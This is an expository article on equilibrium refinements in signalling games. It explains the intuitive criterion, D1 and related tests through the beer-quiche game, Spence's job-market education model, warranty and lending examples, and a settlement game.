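# The intuitive criterion and D1 in signalling games, and what they assume about how signals are read

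## Signalling games and beliefs after an unexpected signal

A signalling game is a model in game theory with two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender has private information that matters to both and takes an action that the receiver can see. The receiver infers what they can about that information and then responds. Economists use such games to study workers who take degrees to show employers that they are able, sellers who offer warranties on used cars, and plaintiffs who demand large settlements because their cases are strong. In their survey *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) add an example from biology, the deer that grows oversized antlers to show that it can survive the handicap.

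The economic literature on signalling goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which showed how education could inform employers about a worker's ability even if it taught the worker nothing useful. Spence also found that the same market could have many equilibria, including some in which education revealed ability fully and some in which it revealed nothing. According to Noldeke and van Damme (1990), Cho and Kreps (1987) gave the first complete game-theoretic analysis of Spence's model in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. There are many equilibria because standard equilibrium concepts let the receiver believe almost anything after a signal that nobody was expected to send, and Cho and Kreps worked on this problem. The intuitive criterion and D1 restrict those beliefs, and each rules out some of the equilibria.

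### The game and its equilibria

Chance first picks the sender's *type* t from a set T. The probability π(t) of each type, the prior, is common knowledge. The sender learns t and chooses a *signal* m from a set M. The receiver sees m but not t, and chooses an action a from a set A. The game then ends, with payoffs u(t, m, a) for the sender and v(t, m, a) for the receiver. A signal enters both payoffs, unlike a *message* (cheap talk), which affects no payoff directly.

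After seeing m, the receiver holds a belief μ, a probability distribution over the types. An action a is a *best response* to m given μ if it maximises the expected payoff Σ μ(t) v(t, m, a), summed over all types t. The best response may depend on the belief, so one can collect every action that is a best response to m for at least one belief. Restricting the beliefs, for instance to those that put all their weight on a particular subset of types, can remove actions from this set but cannot add any.

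When two actions are both optimal for some belief, the receiver may also randomise between them. A *mixed best response* is an action, possibly randomised, that is optimal for a single belief. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory that this can exclude some mixtures even when each action in them is optimal for some belief. For example, suppose an employer's loss is the square of the gap between the wage and a worker's productivity. The employer pays 1 if certain that the worker produces 1, and 2 if certain that the worker produces 2, but no belief makes it optimal to toss a coin between the two wages, because paying about 1.5 would do better. Using mixed best responses amounts to assuming that a sender who departs from the equilibrium knows what the receiver will believe.

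A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player, and a belief after every signal, that satisfy three conditions:

1. Each type of sender chooses a signal that maximises its payoff, given how the receiver would respond to every possible signal.
2. After a signal that some type does send, the receiver's belief follows from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, and the receiver responds optimally to that belief.
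3. After a signal that no type sends, which is an *off-path signal*, the receiver responds optimally to some belief.

In a *pooling* equilibrium every type sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing and acts on the prior. In a *separating* equilibrium each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type. Equilibria in between are *semi-separating*.

### Where Bayes' rule gives out

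Write σ(m | t) for the probability with which type t sends m. Bayes' rule then gives the receiver's belief as

μ(t | m) = σ(m | t) π(t) / Σ σ(m | t′) π(t′).

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the overall probability of seeing the signal m. For an off-path signal, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the belief is undefined. No type sends such a signal in equilibrium, so the equilibrium strategy can't help the receiver work out which type sent it.

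Beliefs after off-path signals matter even though those signals never occur in equilibrium. Each type compares its equilibrium payoff with what it could get from every other signal, including those no type sends, and it avoids the unused signals because of how the receiver would respond. That response depends on the receiver's belief, so the belief can determine whether the equilibrium holds.

Kreps and Sobel describe two ways a receiver can exploit this. Nash equilibrium drops the third condition, so the receiver can threaten to "blow up the world" after an unwelcome signal. The sender avoids the signal, and the receiver never has to carry out the threat. The third condition rules out such threats, because blowing up the world is not a best response to any belief. But it still lets the receiver threaten "with beliefs", by assuming that any off-path signal comes from the worst type and responding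 accordingly. That response is rational given the assumption, which the definition does not restrict.

Requiring *sequential equilibrium*, which imposes further consistency on beliefs in larger games, does not rule out any more equilibria. Zeng (2025) notes in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* that every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in signalling games of this kind is already sequential.

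In Spence's account, experience may not help either. He treated equilibrium as the point where employers' beliefs stop changing as they repeatedly set wages, hire, discover what their workers can do, and revise. Employers soon correct a wrong belief about a level of education that people choose, but a belief about a level nobody chooses can last indefinitely because they never meet an applicant who could disprove it.

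### Beer and quiche

The standard example comes from Cho and Kreps. The sender is either surly, with probability 0.9, or wimpish, with probability 0.1 (many later papers write "strong" and "weak"). A surly sender prefers beer for breakfast and a wimpish one prefers quiche. The receiver sees which breakfast the sender has, then decides whether to start a duel. Bearman (2023), in *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, gives the usual payoffs. The sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and a further 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver gets 1 for duelling a wimpish sender or leaving a surly one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

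| Type and breakfast | Receiver duels | Receiver does not duel |
|---|---|---|
| Surly, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Surly, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Wimpish, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Wimpish, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If the receiver thinks the sender is wimpish with probability q, the expected payoff is q from duelling and 1 − q from refraining. So the receiver duels when q is above one half, refrains when it is below, and is willing to randomise when it is exactly one half.

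Suppose first that both types drink beer. Beer then carries no information, so q stays at 0.1 and the receiver does not duel. The surly type gets 3, the most the game offers, so it has no reason to switch. The wimpish type gets 2. If the receiver would duel with probability d after seeing quiche, the wimpish type would get 1 + 2(1 − d), or 3 − 2d, by switching, which is no better than 2 as long as d is at least one half. A receiver who believes that quiche-eaters are at least as likely to be wimpish as surly can duel that often, so the equilibrium holds.

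Now suppose that both types eat quiche. The receiver again learns nothing and does not duel, but now the wimpish type gets 3 and the surly type gets 2. The surly type would get 3 − 2d by switching to beer, where d is now the probability of a duel after beer. So this is an equilibrium only if the receiver duels beer-drinkers at least half the time, which is optimal only if the receiver thinks a beer-drinker is at least as likely to be wimpish as surly. The definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows that belief, so pooling on quiche is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium too.

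There are no other equilibrium outcomes. If only surly senders drank beer and only wimpish ones ate quiche, the receiver would duel only the quiche-eaters, and the wimpish type would switch to beer to get 2 instead of 1. The reverse arrangement fails because the wimpish type would have a breakfast it dislikes and face a duel. Randomising does not produce another equilibrium either. For the wimpish type to be indifferent, for example, the probability of a duel would have to be higher by one half after quiche than after beer. The surly type would then strictly prefer beer, so only wimpish senders would eat quiche and the receiver would always duel them. The probability of a duel after beer would therefore have to be one half. But at least nine in ten beer-drinkers would be surly, so the receiver would never duel them.

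The receiver's expected payoff is 0.9 in both equilibria. Bearman calculates that the sender's average payoff is 2.9 when both types drink beer and 2.1 when both eat quiche. The average is lower with quiche because the more common type gives up its favourite breakfast.

Pooling on quiche requires the receiver to hold an odd belief, that a beer-drinker would be no more likely to be surly than not. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, show that in every Nash equilibrium in which anyone drinks beer, the odds that a beer-drinker is surly are at least the prior odds of nine to one. The receiver can hold the odd belief only because nobody drinks beer when both types pool on quiche, so Bayes' rule never applies to it.

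### Education as a signal

Spence's model has more signals to choose from, and many more equilibria. In the two-type version that Zeng uses, a worker's productivity t is 1 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. The worker chooses an amount of education m ≥ 0, which costs m/t and has no effect on productivity. Employers see m and pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect, so a worker they believe is the low type with probability q earns 2 − q. The usual justification for this wage is that two firms with the same information, competing for the worker, would each bid the worker's full expected productivity. The worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

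Education can carry information because it costs the low type more than the high type. One more unit costs the low type 1 and the high type one half. A wage rise just large enough to persuade the low type to take more education is therefore more than enough to persuade the high type. This is the *single-crossing* property. The name comes from a diagram with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical. In this model, the combinations that a given type likes equally well form a straight line with slope 1/t, which is 1 for the low type and one half for the high type. Because the slopes differ, a line for one type crosses a line for the other only once.

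In Kreps and Sobel's general form of the condition, two signals are each paired with a response that is optimal for some belief, and if a type weakly prefers the pair with the higher signal, every higher type strictly prefers it. Education costs of m/t satisfy this condition. If type t weakly prefers (m, w) to (m′, w′), where m > m′, then w − w′ is at least (m − m′)/t, which is smaller for any higher type. So in any equilibrium, a higher type never takes less education than a lower one. Beer and quiche has the same property if surly ranks above wimpish and beer above quiche. The condition is common in applied work, but Kreps and Sobel mention models of litigation in which it is not a natural assumption.

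Consider the separating equilibria. Employers recognise the low type and pay it 1. No belief could lead them to pay less than that, so the low type has nothing to lose by dropping education altogether and chooses m = 0. The high type chooses some positive amount, h, and earns 2. Two conditions pin down the possible values of h:

- The low type must not want to imitate the high type, so 2 − h ≤ 1, which means h ≥ 1.
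- The high type must not want to give up education and earn 1, so 2 − h/2 ≥ 1, which means h ≤ 2.

Any h from 1 to 2 separates the two types, provided employers believe that a worker with any other level of education is a low type. Spence excluded the end points because he wanted each group to have a strict preference. If education cost both types the same, the two bounds would coincide, and both types would have the same reasons to choose any given level of education.

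Among these equilibria, the one with the least education has h = 1. The low type takes no education and gets 1, and the high type takes one unit and gets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Economists call this the *Riley outcome*, after a 1979 paper by John Riley. Each type signals only as much as it takes to deter the types below it from imitating it. The same rule applies with more types. When Zeng adds a third type with productivity 3, the education levels become 0, 1 and 3, with payoffs of 1, 1.5 and 2. In every other separating equilibrium of the two-type model, the high type takes more education than it needs to, and the low type is no better off. At h = 2, the extra education cancels the high type's entire gain and leaves it with 1, the same as the low type.

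There are also pooling equilibria. If neither type takes any education, employers pay everyone the average productivity, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p, which is also each type's payoff because nobody bears the cost of education. Neither type has a reason to deviate if employers would take any educated worker for a low type and pay 1. Pooling can also survive under less pessimistic beliefs. In Spence's own version, employers treat education below some threshold as uninformative and are certain that anyone above it is the high type. Pooling at zero is still an equilibrium if the threshold is higher than 2p, because reaching it would cost the high type more than the extra wage.

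Both types can also pool on a positive amount of education, k. They earn 2 − p, and employers pay 1 to anyone with a different amount. As k rises, the low type is the first to gain by leaving the pool. It stays if 2 − p − k ≥ 1, so k can be anything up to 1 − p. Spence concluded that an educational requirement could be stable even if employers learn nothing from it about the people who meet it.

There are also equilibria with k between 1 − p and 1. In these, the high type chooses k, and the low type randomises between k and no education. The low type chooses k just often enough to make the wage at k equal 1 + k, which leaves it indifferent between the two. With p = 0.5 and k = 0.75, for instance, the low type chooses k with probability one third. A quarter of the workers with that much education are then low types, so the wage is 1.75.

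| Equilibrium | Low type's education | High type's education | Low type's payoff | High type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Other separating | 0 | h, above 1 and up to 2 | 1 | 2 − h/2 |
| Pooling at zero | 0 | 0 | 2 − p | 2 − p |
| Other pooling | k, up to 1 − p | k | 2 − p − k | 2 − p − k/2 |
| Semi-separating | 0 or k, with k between 1 − p and 1 | k | 1 | 1 + k/2 |

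The list is incomplete, since the high type randomises in some other equilibria. But it shows how little the model predicts on its own, because for any amount of education from 0 to 2 there is an equilibrium in which the high type chooses exactly that amount.

Payoffs in the Riley outcome do not depend on p, but pooling at zero gives both types 2 − p, which rises as low types become rarer. The low type always prefers pooling, and the high type prefers it when 2 − p exceeds 1.5, that is, when fewer than half of workers are low types. If one worker in ten is a low type, both types get 1.9 by pooling at zero, compared with 1 for the low type and 1.5 for the high type in the Riley outcome.

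## What the intuitive criterion requires

The intuitive criterion limits what a receiver may believe after an off-path signal. It excludes every type that would get a lower payoff from sending that signal than from the equilibrium being tested, however favourably the receiver responded. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain from the signal, the equilibrium fails.

### From warranties to a general test

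Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied this kind of reasoning to a monopolist who knows how likely a product is to break down and sells it to buyers who don't. A full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss from a breakdown, so the buyer has no reason to care about quality, and a seller of any quality can sell on those terms. Grossman then considered a seller who offers a smaller warranty at a lower price.

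Suppose, for example, that a good product breaks down one time in ten and a bad one half the time. The seller takes 50 off the full warranty and 15 off the price. The smaller warranty saves the seller of a good product 5 on average, which is less than the 15 lost on the price. It saves the seller of a bad product 25. Only the seller of a bad product gains, so the buyer can infer that the product is bad. The buyer of a bad product loses 25 on average from the smaller warranty and saves only 15 on the price, so the buyer refuses.

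Grossman stressed that buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, because they only have to work out who would profit from the offer. His benchmark is the profit from a full warranty, which the seller can count on because the full warranty sells regardless of what buyers believe. The intuitive criterion instead uses the type's equilibrium payoff, which depends on how the receiver interprets signals in that equilibrium.

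Kreps and Sobel credit Grossman with introducing the idea informally. Others used it in particular examples before Cho and Kreps gave it a general definition in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. Banks and Sobel (1987), who worked on related restrictions at the same time, wrote that a 1985 paper by Kreps had stimulated their interest.

### The two steps

Let u\*(t) be type t's payoff in a given equilibrium. For any set of types S and signal m, let BR(S, m) be the set of actions that are best responses to m for some belief that puts all its weight on S. The test has two steps for each off-path signal m.

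1. Find the most that each type could get from m if the receiver might hold any belief at all. If even this is less than u\*(t), the signal is *equilibrium dominated* for type t. Strike out every such type. The types that remain are

   S(m) = { t : max u(t, m, a) ≥ u\*(t) }, with the maximum taken over a in BR(T, m).

2. Find the least that each remaining type could get from m if the receiver's belief puts all its weight on S(m). The equilibrium fails if, for some t in S(m),

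   min u(t, m, a) > u\*(t), with the minimum taken over a in BR(S(m), m).

An equilibrium passes if it doesn't fail at any off-path signal.

Zeng describes the first step as a best-case analysis for the sender and the second as a worst-case analysis. Both make the test cautious. A type drops out only if every rational response to the signal would leave it worse off than in equilibrium, so a type that could exactly match its equilibrium payoff stays in. An equilibrium fails only if some remaining type would gain from the signal under every belief the receiver may still hold, which means the equilibrium depends on a belief that the test rules out.

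Wolitzky points out that on-path signals already satisfy the restriction. A type never sends a signal that would give it less than its equilibrium payoff, so if another type sends that signal, Bayes' rule gives the first type probability zero. The criterion extends this property to signals that no type sends in equilibrium.

The formulas leave out randomised responses by the receiver. A type's payoff from a randomised response lies between its payoffs from the actions in the mixture, so the best and worst cases are always single actions. The formulas also leave out the prior, which affects the test only through the equilibrium payoffs. Once a type has been ruled out, its prior probability makes no difference.

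### What the test leaves open

The criterion doesn't restrict how the receiver divides belief among the remaining types. Suppose two types survive the first step, and one is a hundred times as common as the other. The receiver may still be certain that the signal came from the rarer type. An equilibrium can therefore pass because of a very pessimistic belief, as long as the signal isn't equilibrium dominated for the type the receiver suspects.

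The worst case can also differ from type to type, so an equilibrium can pass the test as stated above even if deterring two types takes two different beliefs. Some authors use a stricter version in which the receiver's actual belief in the equilibrium must put no weight on the excluded types, so one response has to deter every type. With only two types, both versions keep the same outcomes.

If a signal is equilibrium dominated for every type, the criterion puts no restriction on beliefs. Ray (2006) explains in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium* that nobody could have sent such a signal on purpose, so the receiver has to treat it as a mistake, which any type could make. Leaving beliefs unrestricted can't threaten the equilibrium, because every type would lose by sending the signal whatever the receiver believed.

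Cho and Kreps also described an iterated version. Suppose a signal is equilibrium dominated for type A, and type B would gain from sending it only if the receiver mistook B for A. The basic test excludes only A. But a receiver who has excluded A will no longer give the response B needs, so B has no reason to send the signal either, and the iterated version excludes B as well. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, formalized this as a repeated deletion of types and responses. They changed the original definition slightly so that the receiver always has some response left, and an outcome automatically passes at any signal for which every type is eventually excluded.

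Sobel and colleagues' main result about the iterated test uses a new game in which the sender either takes its equilibrium payoff for certain or sends one of the unused signals. Each type is a separate player, free to make its own guess about the receiver. They proved that an outcome passes the iterated test exactly when taking the certain payoff is *rationalizable* for every type, meaning that it survives repeated elimination of choices that no reasonable guess could justify. The test therefore assumes that the receiver regards a deviation as a decision to give up a guaranteed payoff in the hope of a better one.

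### Beer or quiche

The beer-quiche game has two pooling equilibria, and each leaves one breakfast unused. The first step of the intuitive criterion is to compare each type's equilibrium payoff with the most it could get from the unused breakfast, which is its payoff if the receiver doesn't duel.

| Equilibrium | Type | Equilibrium payoff | Best payoff from the unused breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
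| Both eat quiche | Surly | 2 | 3 |
| Both eat quiche | Wimpish | 3 | 2 |
| Both drink beer | Surly | 3 | 2 |
| Both drink beer | Wimpish | 2 | 3 |

When both types eat quiche, beer is the unused breakfast. The wimpish type already has its favourite breakfast and no duel, so beer is equilibrium dominated for it. The receiver must therefore be certain that a beer-drinker is surly, and the only best response is not to duel. The surly type would then get 3 from beer instead of 2 from quiche, so pooling on quiche fails the criterion.

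When both types drink beer, the unused breakfast is quiche, and the surly type has nothing to gain by switching to it. The criterion therefore requires the receiver to be certain that a quiche-eater is wimpish, and the receiver responds with a duel. The wimpish type would then get 1 from switching, less than the 2 it gets from beer, so pooling on beer passes. The equilibrium already required the receiver to think a quiche-eater at least as likely to be wimpish as surly, and the criterion strengthens that belief to certainty.

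The result does not depend on how strongly the wimpish type prefers quiche. Suppose it gets only 0.01 for having quiche, rather than 1. It then gets 2.01 when both types pool on quiche, and could get at most 2 from beer. The criterion still requires the receiver to be certain that no wimpish sender would drink beer, even though one who did so without provoking a duel would lose only 0.01. That certainty is hard to justify if the receiver thinks that senders sometimes make small mistakes or misjudge what will happen.

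### Why only the Riley outcome survives with two types

Suppose both types in the two-type education model pool at zero, so that each gets 2 − p, where p is the share of low types. A worker then unexpectedly takes m units of education. At best, the low type would earn the high type's wage of 2 and get 2 − m, which is less than 2 − p whenever m is greater than p. Education is half as burdensome for the high type, so at the same wage it would get 2 − m/2, which is more than 2 − p whenever m is less than 2p. Any level of education between p and 2p is therefore equilibrium dominated for the low type but not for the high type. Employers must conclude that the worker is the high type and pay 2. The high type gains by deviating, so pooling at zero fails the intuitive criterion.

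If one worker in ten is a low type, for instance, the pooled payoff is 1.9. A worker who takes 0.15 units of education and earns 2 ends up with 1.85 as a low type and 1.925 as a high type, so only the high type gains. The range of education levels that breaks the pooling equilibrium narrows as low types become rarer, but it never disappears. The criterion also rules out the version of the equilibrium in which employers set a threshold above 2p and treat any education below it as uninformative, because they would have to ignore education that only the high type could gain from.

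The same argument works whenever both types sometimes choose the same level of education, k. Some workers at k are low types, so the wage there, w, is less than 2. Any level between k + (2 − w) and k + 2(2 − w) separates the types. In the semi-separating example above, where half the workers are low types and the wage at 0.75 units is 1.75, any level between 1 and 1.25 breaks the equilibrium. At 1.1 units, the low type could get at most 0.9, compared with 1 in equilibrium, while the high type would get 1.45 instead of 1.375.

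That leaves the separating equilibria, in which the high type takes h units, with h between 1 and 2. If h is more than 1, a low type that took any level m between 1 and h would get less than its equilibrium payoff of 1, even at a wage of 2. Employers must therefore take a worker who chooses m for a high type, so the high type can cut its education from h to m and still earn 2. At h = 2, for example, it could take 1.2 units and get 1.4 instead of 1. Ray uses these two arguments, one against sharing a level and one against excess education, to prove that only the Riley outcome can survive.

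The Riley outcome, with h = 1, passes the intuitive criterion. Above one unit, the signal is equilibrium dominated for both types. The low type would get less than 1 even with a wage of 2, and the high type would get more education without earning more than the 2 it already earns. Between zero and one unit, both types could gain if employers were optimistic enough, so the criterion rules out neither. Employers may then assume that the worker is a low type and pay 1, which deters both types from deviating.

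So the Riley outcome depends on the test leaving employers free to choose how to weigh the remaining types. A low type who takes half a unit would get more than 1 if the wage were above 1.5. To deter this deviation, employers must believe that a worker with half a unit is at least as likely to be a low type as a high type. If only one worker in ten is a low type and employers applied that proportion to workers with half a unit, they would pay 1.9 and both types would deviate. The criterion permits the more pessimistic belief, however rare low types are.

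The result is the same for every value of p, even when both types would be better off pooling. This is the basis of the Stiglitz critique. Cho and Kreps conceded, in a line Zeng quotes, that their criterion "is not completely intuitive".

### Three or more types

With two types, the wage that might tempt the low type to imitate is the same wage the high type can count on once employers rule out the low type. With three types, these wages can differ. Suppose the low and middle types pool, and the middle type wants to show that it isn't the low type by getting more education. Wolitzky explains that this may not work, because employers can rule out the low type only if the extra education would leave it worse off even at the top type's wage. The middle type can't count on that wage, since employers may still believe the worker is a middle type and pay accordingly. If it gets enough education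 to rule out the low type, the wage it can count on may not make up for the extra education.

The top type doesn't have this problem, because the wage that would lead lower types to imitate it is the wage it would earn itself. It can always leave a pool by taking slightly more than the most education the next type down would accept in return for the top wage. But equilibria in which only lower types pool can survive, so with three or more types the intuitive criterion still removes many equilibria but generally doesn't ensure full separation.

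The difficulty depends on who proposes the price. Kreps and Sobel analyse a version in which a car seller proposes both the length of a warranty and a price, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. An imitator can then get no more than the proposed price, however optimistic the buyer is. The highest type in any pool can propose a slightly longer warranty and a slightly higher price, chosen so that it would gain if the buyer accepted and every lower type would lose. The buyer must then attribute the offer to that type or a higher one, and so accepts. If warranties can be as long as the seller likes, and under some further conditions on costs and benefits, the criterion selects the Riley outcome for any finite number of types.

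### A case in which the criterion selects pooling

Pooling on beer shows that the criterion doesn't always lead to separation. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) gives an economic example in which the criterion selects a pooling equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium it rules out.

A borrower offers an interest rate r, which is the signal. An investor sees the rate and decides how much to lend, i. The loan is worth 2i to the borrower, who can either repay it with interest, i(1 + r), or default and lose an endowment to the investor. Only the borrower knows the size of the endowment. A rich borrower has more than 0.3 and a poor one has 0.1, and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the borrower is rich. Lending costs the investor i + i²/2, so an investor who is sure of repayment lends i = r.

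In one equilibrium, both types offer a rate of 0.5. The investor expects the poor borrower to default and lends only 0.2. The rich borrower repays 0.3 and is left with 0.1. The poor borrower defaults, loses its endowment of 0.1 and is left with 0.3. If anyone offers a different rate, the investor assumes the borrower is poor.

Now suppose a borrower offers a rate of 0.19. The investor would lend at most 0.19, and only if sure of repayment. A poor borrower would still default, and would get 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.28. This is less than its equilibrium payoff of 0.3, so the offer is equilibrium dominated for it. Since a poor borrower won't repay, the lower rate doesn't help it, and the loan is slightly smaller. A rich borrower does pay the interest, and at the lower rate it would get about 0.154 instead of 0.1. The investor must therefore conclude that the borrower is rich and lend 0.19. The rich borrower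 gains from making the offer, so the equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion.

In the equilibrium that survives, both types offer a rate of about 0.092, borrow the same amount and repay it. Each type gets about 0.083. The offer of 0.19 can't break this equilibrium, because a poor borrower could get up to 0.28 from it and so might gain by making it. The investor may therefore assume that the borrower is poor, and would then lend only about 0.084, leaving either type with about 0.068. The offer is equilibrium dominated for the poor borrower in the other equilibrium because that borrower's equilibrium payoff is higher there.

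Both types of borrower and the investor do worse in the equilibrium that survives the criterion than in the one that fails it. The investor's expected payoff is about 0.004 instead of 0.04. There is no equilibrium in which the two types offer different rates, because a poor borrower would copy any offer that brought the rich one a larger loan.

Li proves a general version of the result for contracts that one party may be tempted to break. In every equilibrium that passes the criterion, all types of that party get what the most tempted type would get if everyone knew its type. This payoff is the lowest that any type can get in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and it stays the same however unlikely the most tempted type is.

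## What D1 requires and when it selects one outcome

The intuitive criterion rules out a type only if no rational response to the signal could make deviating worthwhile for that type. D1 also compares the types that remain. Suppose every response that would make one type willing to deviate would make a second type strictly better off deviating. D1 then requires the receiver to give the first type zero probability. In Spence's model, D1 selects the Riley outcome with any number of types, while the intuitive criterion guarantees this only with two types. The D1 result depends on features of Spence's model, and pooling can survive in signalling games that lack them.

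### Comparing the types that could gain

Take an equilibrium that gives type t a payoff of u\*(t), and an off-path signal m. Let MBR(T, m) be the set of mixed best responses to m for all possible beliefs about the sender's type. For each type, define two subsets:

D(t, m) = { α in MBR(T, m) : u(t, m, α) > u\*(t) }

D⁰(t, m) = { α in MBR(T, m) : u(t, m, α) = u\*(t) }

D(t, m) contains the responses that would make type t strictly better off than in equilibrium, and D⁰(t, m) contains those that would leave it exactly as well off. D1 rules out type t after m if there is some one other type t′ for which

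D(t, m) ∪ D⁰(t, m) ⊆ D(t′, m), where D(t′, m) is not empty.

Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, add the condition that D(t′, m) is not empty. This keeps D1 from ruling out every type after a signal that no type could gain from. D1 instead leaves beliefs after such a signal unrestricted, as the intuitive criterion does.

An equilibrium passes D1 if, after every off-path signal, the receiver has a mixed best response to some belief about the types D1 has not ruled out, and that response deters every type from deviating. Wolitzky points out that this is stricter than the intuitive criterion in two ways. First, D1 rules out every type whose equilibrium payoff beats anything the signal could bring, as the intuitive criterion does, and it can rule out others too. Second, a single response has to deter all types, whereas the intuitive criterion allows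 a different response to deter each type.

*Signaling Games* (Banks 1986), a doctoral thesis whose first chapter is joint work with Joel Sobel, gives an example about an accident claim. The defendant knows whether they were negligent, but the plaintiff doesn't. The defendant offers a settlement of 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, a court discovers the truth. Going to court costs an innocent defendant 6 and brings the plaintiff nothing. It costs a negligent defendant 11 and brings the plaintiff 5.

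In one equilibrium both types offer 5, and the plaintiff would refuse an offer of 3. Refusing is rational if the plaintiff thinks a defendant who offers 3 is negligent with probability at least 3/5. The intuitive criterion allows this belief, because either type would save 2 if the plaintiff accepted the lower offer.

But the two types need different chances of acceptance to gain from offering 3. If the plaintiff would accept 3 with probability r, an innocent defendant who offers it expects to lose 6 − 3r, which is less than 5 when r is above 1/3. A negligent defendant expects to lose 11 − 8r, which is less than 5 only when r is above 3/4. Any response that makes the negligent type willing to offer 3 therefore makes the innocent type strictly prefer to offer it. Under D1 the plaintiff must conclude that the defendant is innocent and would get nothing in court, so the plaintiff accepts 3 and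 the equilibrium fails.

### Divinity, universal divinity and never a weak best response

Banks and Sobel (1987) introduced this way of comparing types in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, and Cho and Kreps introduced the name D1 in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. Cho and Sobel attribute the idea and the name in the same way. Banks and Sobel's own concept, *divine equilibrium*, is weaker than D1.

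Banks finds the beliefs that divinity allows by supposing that all types expect the same response to the signal. A type that would gain sends it, a type that would lose does not, and an indifferent type may do either. Combining these choices with the prior gives a belief about who sent the signal. The receiver may hold any belief that arises this way from some response, or any average of such beliefs. The receiver's best responses to these beliefs form a smaller set of responses that the types can expect, and Banks repeats the calculation with that set.

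In the settlement game, only the innocent type makes the low offer when r is between 1/3 and 3/4, and both types make it when r is higher. So after a low offer, the plaintiff's belief that the defendant is innocent can lie anywhere between the prior and certainty. Divinity therefore rejects the equilibrium if the prior probability of negligence is below 3/5 and accepts it otherwise.

*Universal divinity* allows only beliefs that pass this test under every prior. In the settlement game, the only such belief is that the defendant is certainly innocent, so the equilibrium fails no matter how common negligence is. Likewise, given the equilibrium payoffs, a type's rarity doesn't affect whether D1 rules it out.

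Banks concedes that giving every type the same expectation "may seem odd, since there is only one Sender". The types represent different facts that one sender might know, and a sender who knew different facts might also expect a different response from the receiver. D1 also assumes that all types share the same expectation, because it compares what two types would do given the same response.

*Never a weak best response* (NWBR), which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in their work on strategic stability, is stricter still. It rules out a type if each response that leaves that type indifferent to deviating would make some other type strictly prefer to deviate. The table lists the tests in order, following the conditions that Cho and Sobel give.

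| Test | When it rules out type t after a signal that some type could gain from |
|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | No response would make t willing to deviate |
| D1 | Every response that makes t willing makes one particular other type eager |
| Universal divinity | Every response that makes t willing makes some other type eager, though not always the same one |
| NWBR | Every response that leaves t exactly indifferent makes some other type eager, though not always the same one |

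Each condition is easier to meet than the one above it, so each test rules out at least as many types as the one above. In a hiring game from Wolitzky, an equilibrium passes D1 because no single type is always more eager to deviate than the type the receiver suspects, but it fails NWBR.

A stricter test isn't always more convincing. Cho and Sobel object when an equilibrium fails NWBR only because a type that the test has already ruled out would like to deviate. If the receiver is sure that this type did not send the signal, its wish to do so seems a poor reason to reject the equilibrium. D1 and universal divinity never reject an equilibrium for that reason.

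Every signalling game with finitely many types, signals and actions has at least one equilibrium that passes NWBR, and so passes all four tests. This doesn't automatically extend to models like Spence's, where education can take any value. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* gives conditions under which the outcomes of finite approximations converge to an equilibrium of the infinite game, which establishes existence for one class of such games.

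### Three types of worker

In Spence's model every type wants a higher wage, so D1 is easy to apply. For each type, there is a wage at which choosing an unexpected level of education would be exactly as good as its equilibrium payoff, and the type would gain from deviating at any higher wage. The type with the lowest such wage is the most willing to deviate. If employers could rationally pay more than that wage, D1 requires them to attribute the education to that type.

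Suppose productivity is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, and education again costs m/t. Consider an equilibrium in which the lower two types take no education. Their average productivity is 0.75/0.55, so employers pay them about 1.36. The top type takes 3.27 units, just enough to stop the middle type from imitating it, and its payoff is 3 − 3.27/3, or about 1.91. Employers believe that anyone with a different amount of education is the low type and pay them 1.

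Now a worker turns up with one unit of education.

| Productivity | Equilibrium payoff | Cost of one unit | Wage that justifies deviating | Payoff if the wage is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1 | 2.36 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.33 | 2.24 | 1.67 |

The middle type needs the lowest wage to deviate. Any wage that would tempt either of the other types would make the middle type strictly better off, so D1 requires employers to conclude that the worker has productivity 2 and to pay 2. The middle type then gets 1.5 by deviating instead of 1.36, so the equilibrium fails D1.

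The intuitive criterion can't break this equilibrium at any level of education:

- Up to 1.64 units, even the low type would gain if employers paid the top wage of 3. The criterion rules out nobody, so employers may assume that the worker is the low type and pay 1, which deters everyone.
- From 1.64 to 3.27 units, the criterion rules out the low type. Employers may still assume that the worker is the middle type and pay 2. But the middle type would then get at most 1.18 and the top type at most 1.45, so neither deviates.
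- Above 3.27 units, no type could gain even at a wage of 3.

This does not depend on the probabilities. If the lower two types earn a wage w by pooling, ruling out the low type takes at least 3 − w units of education. A middle type that took that much education and earned 2 would be left with 0.5 + w/2. That is less than w whenever w is above 1, which is always true if the pool includes middle types.

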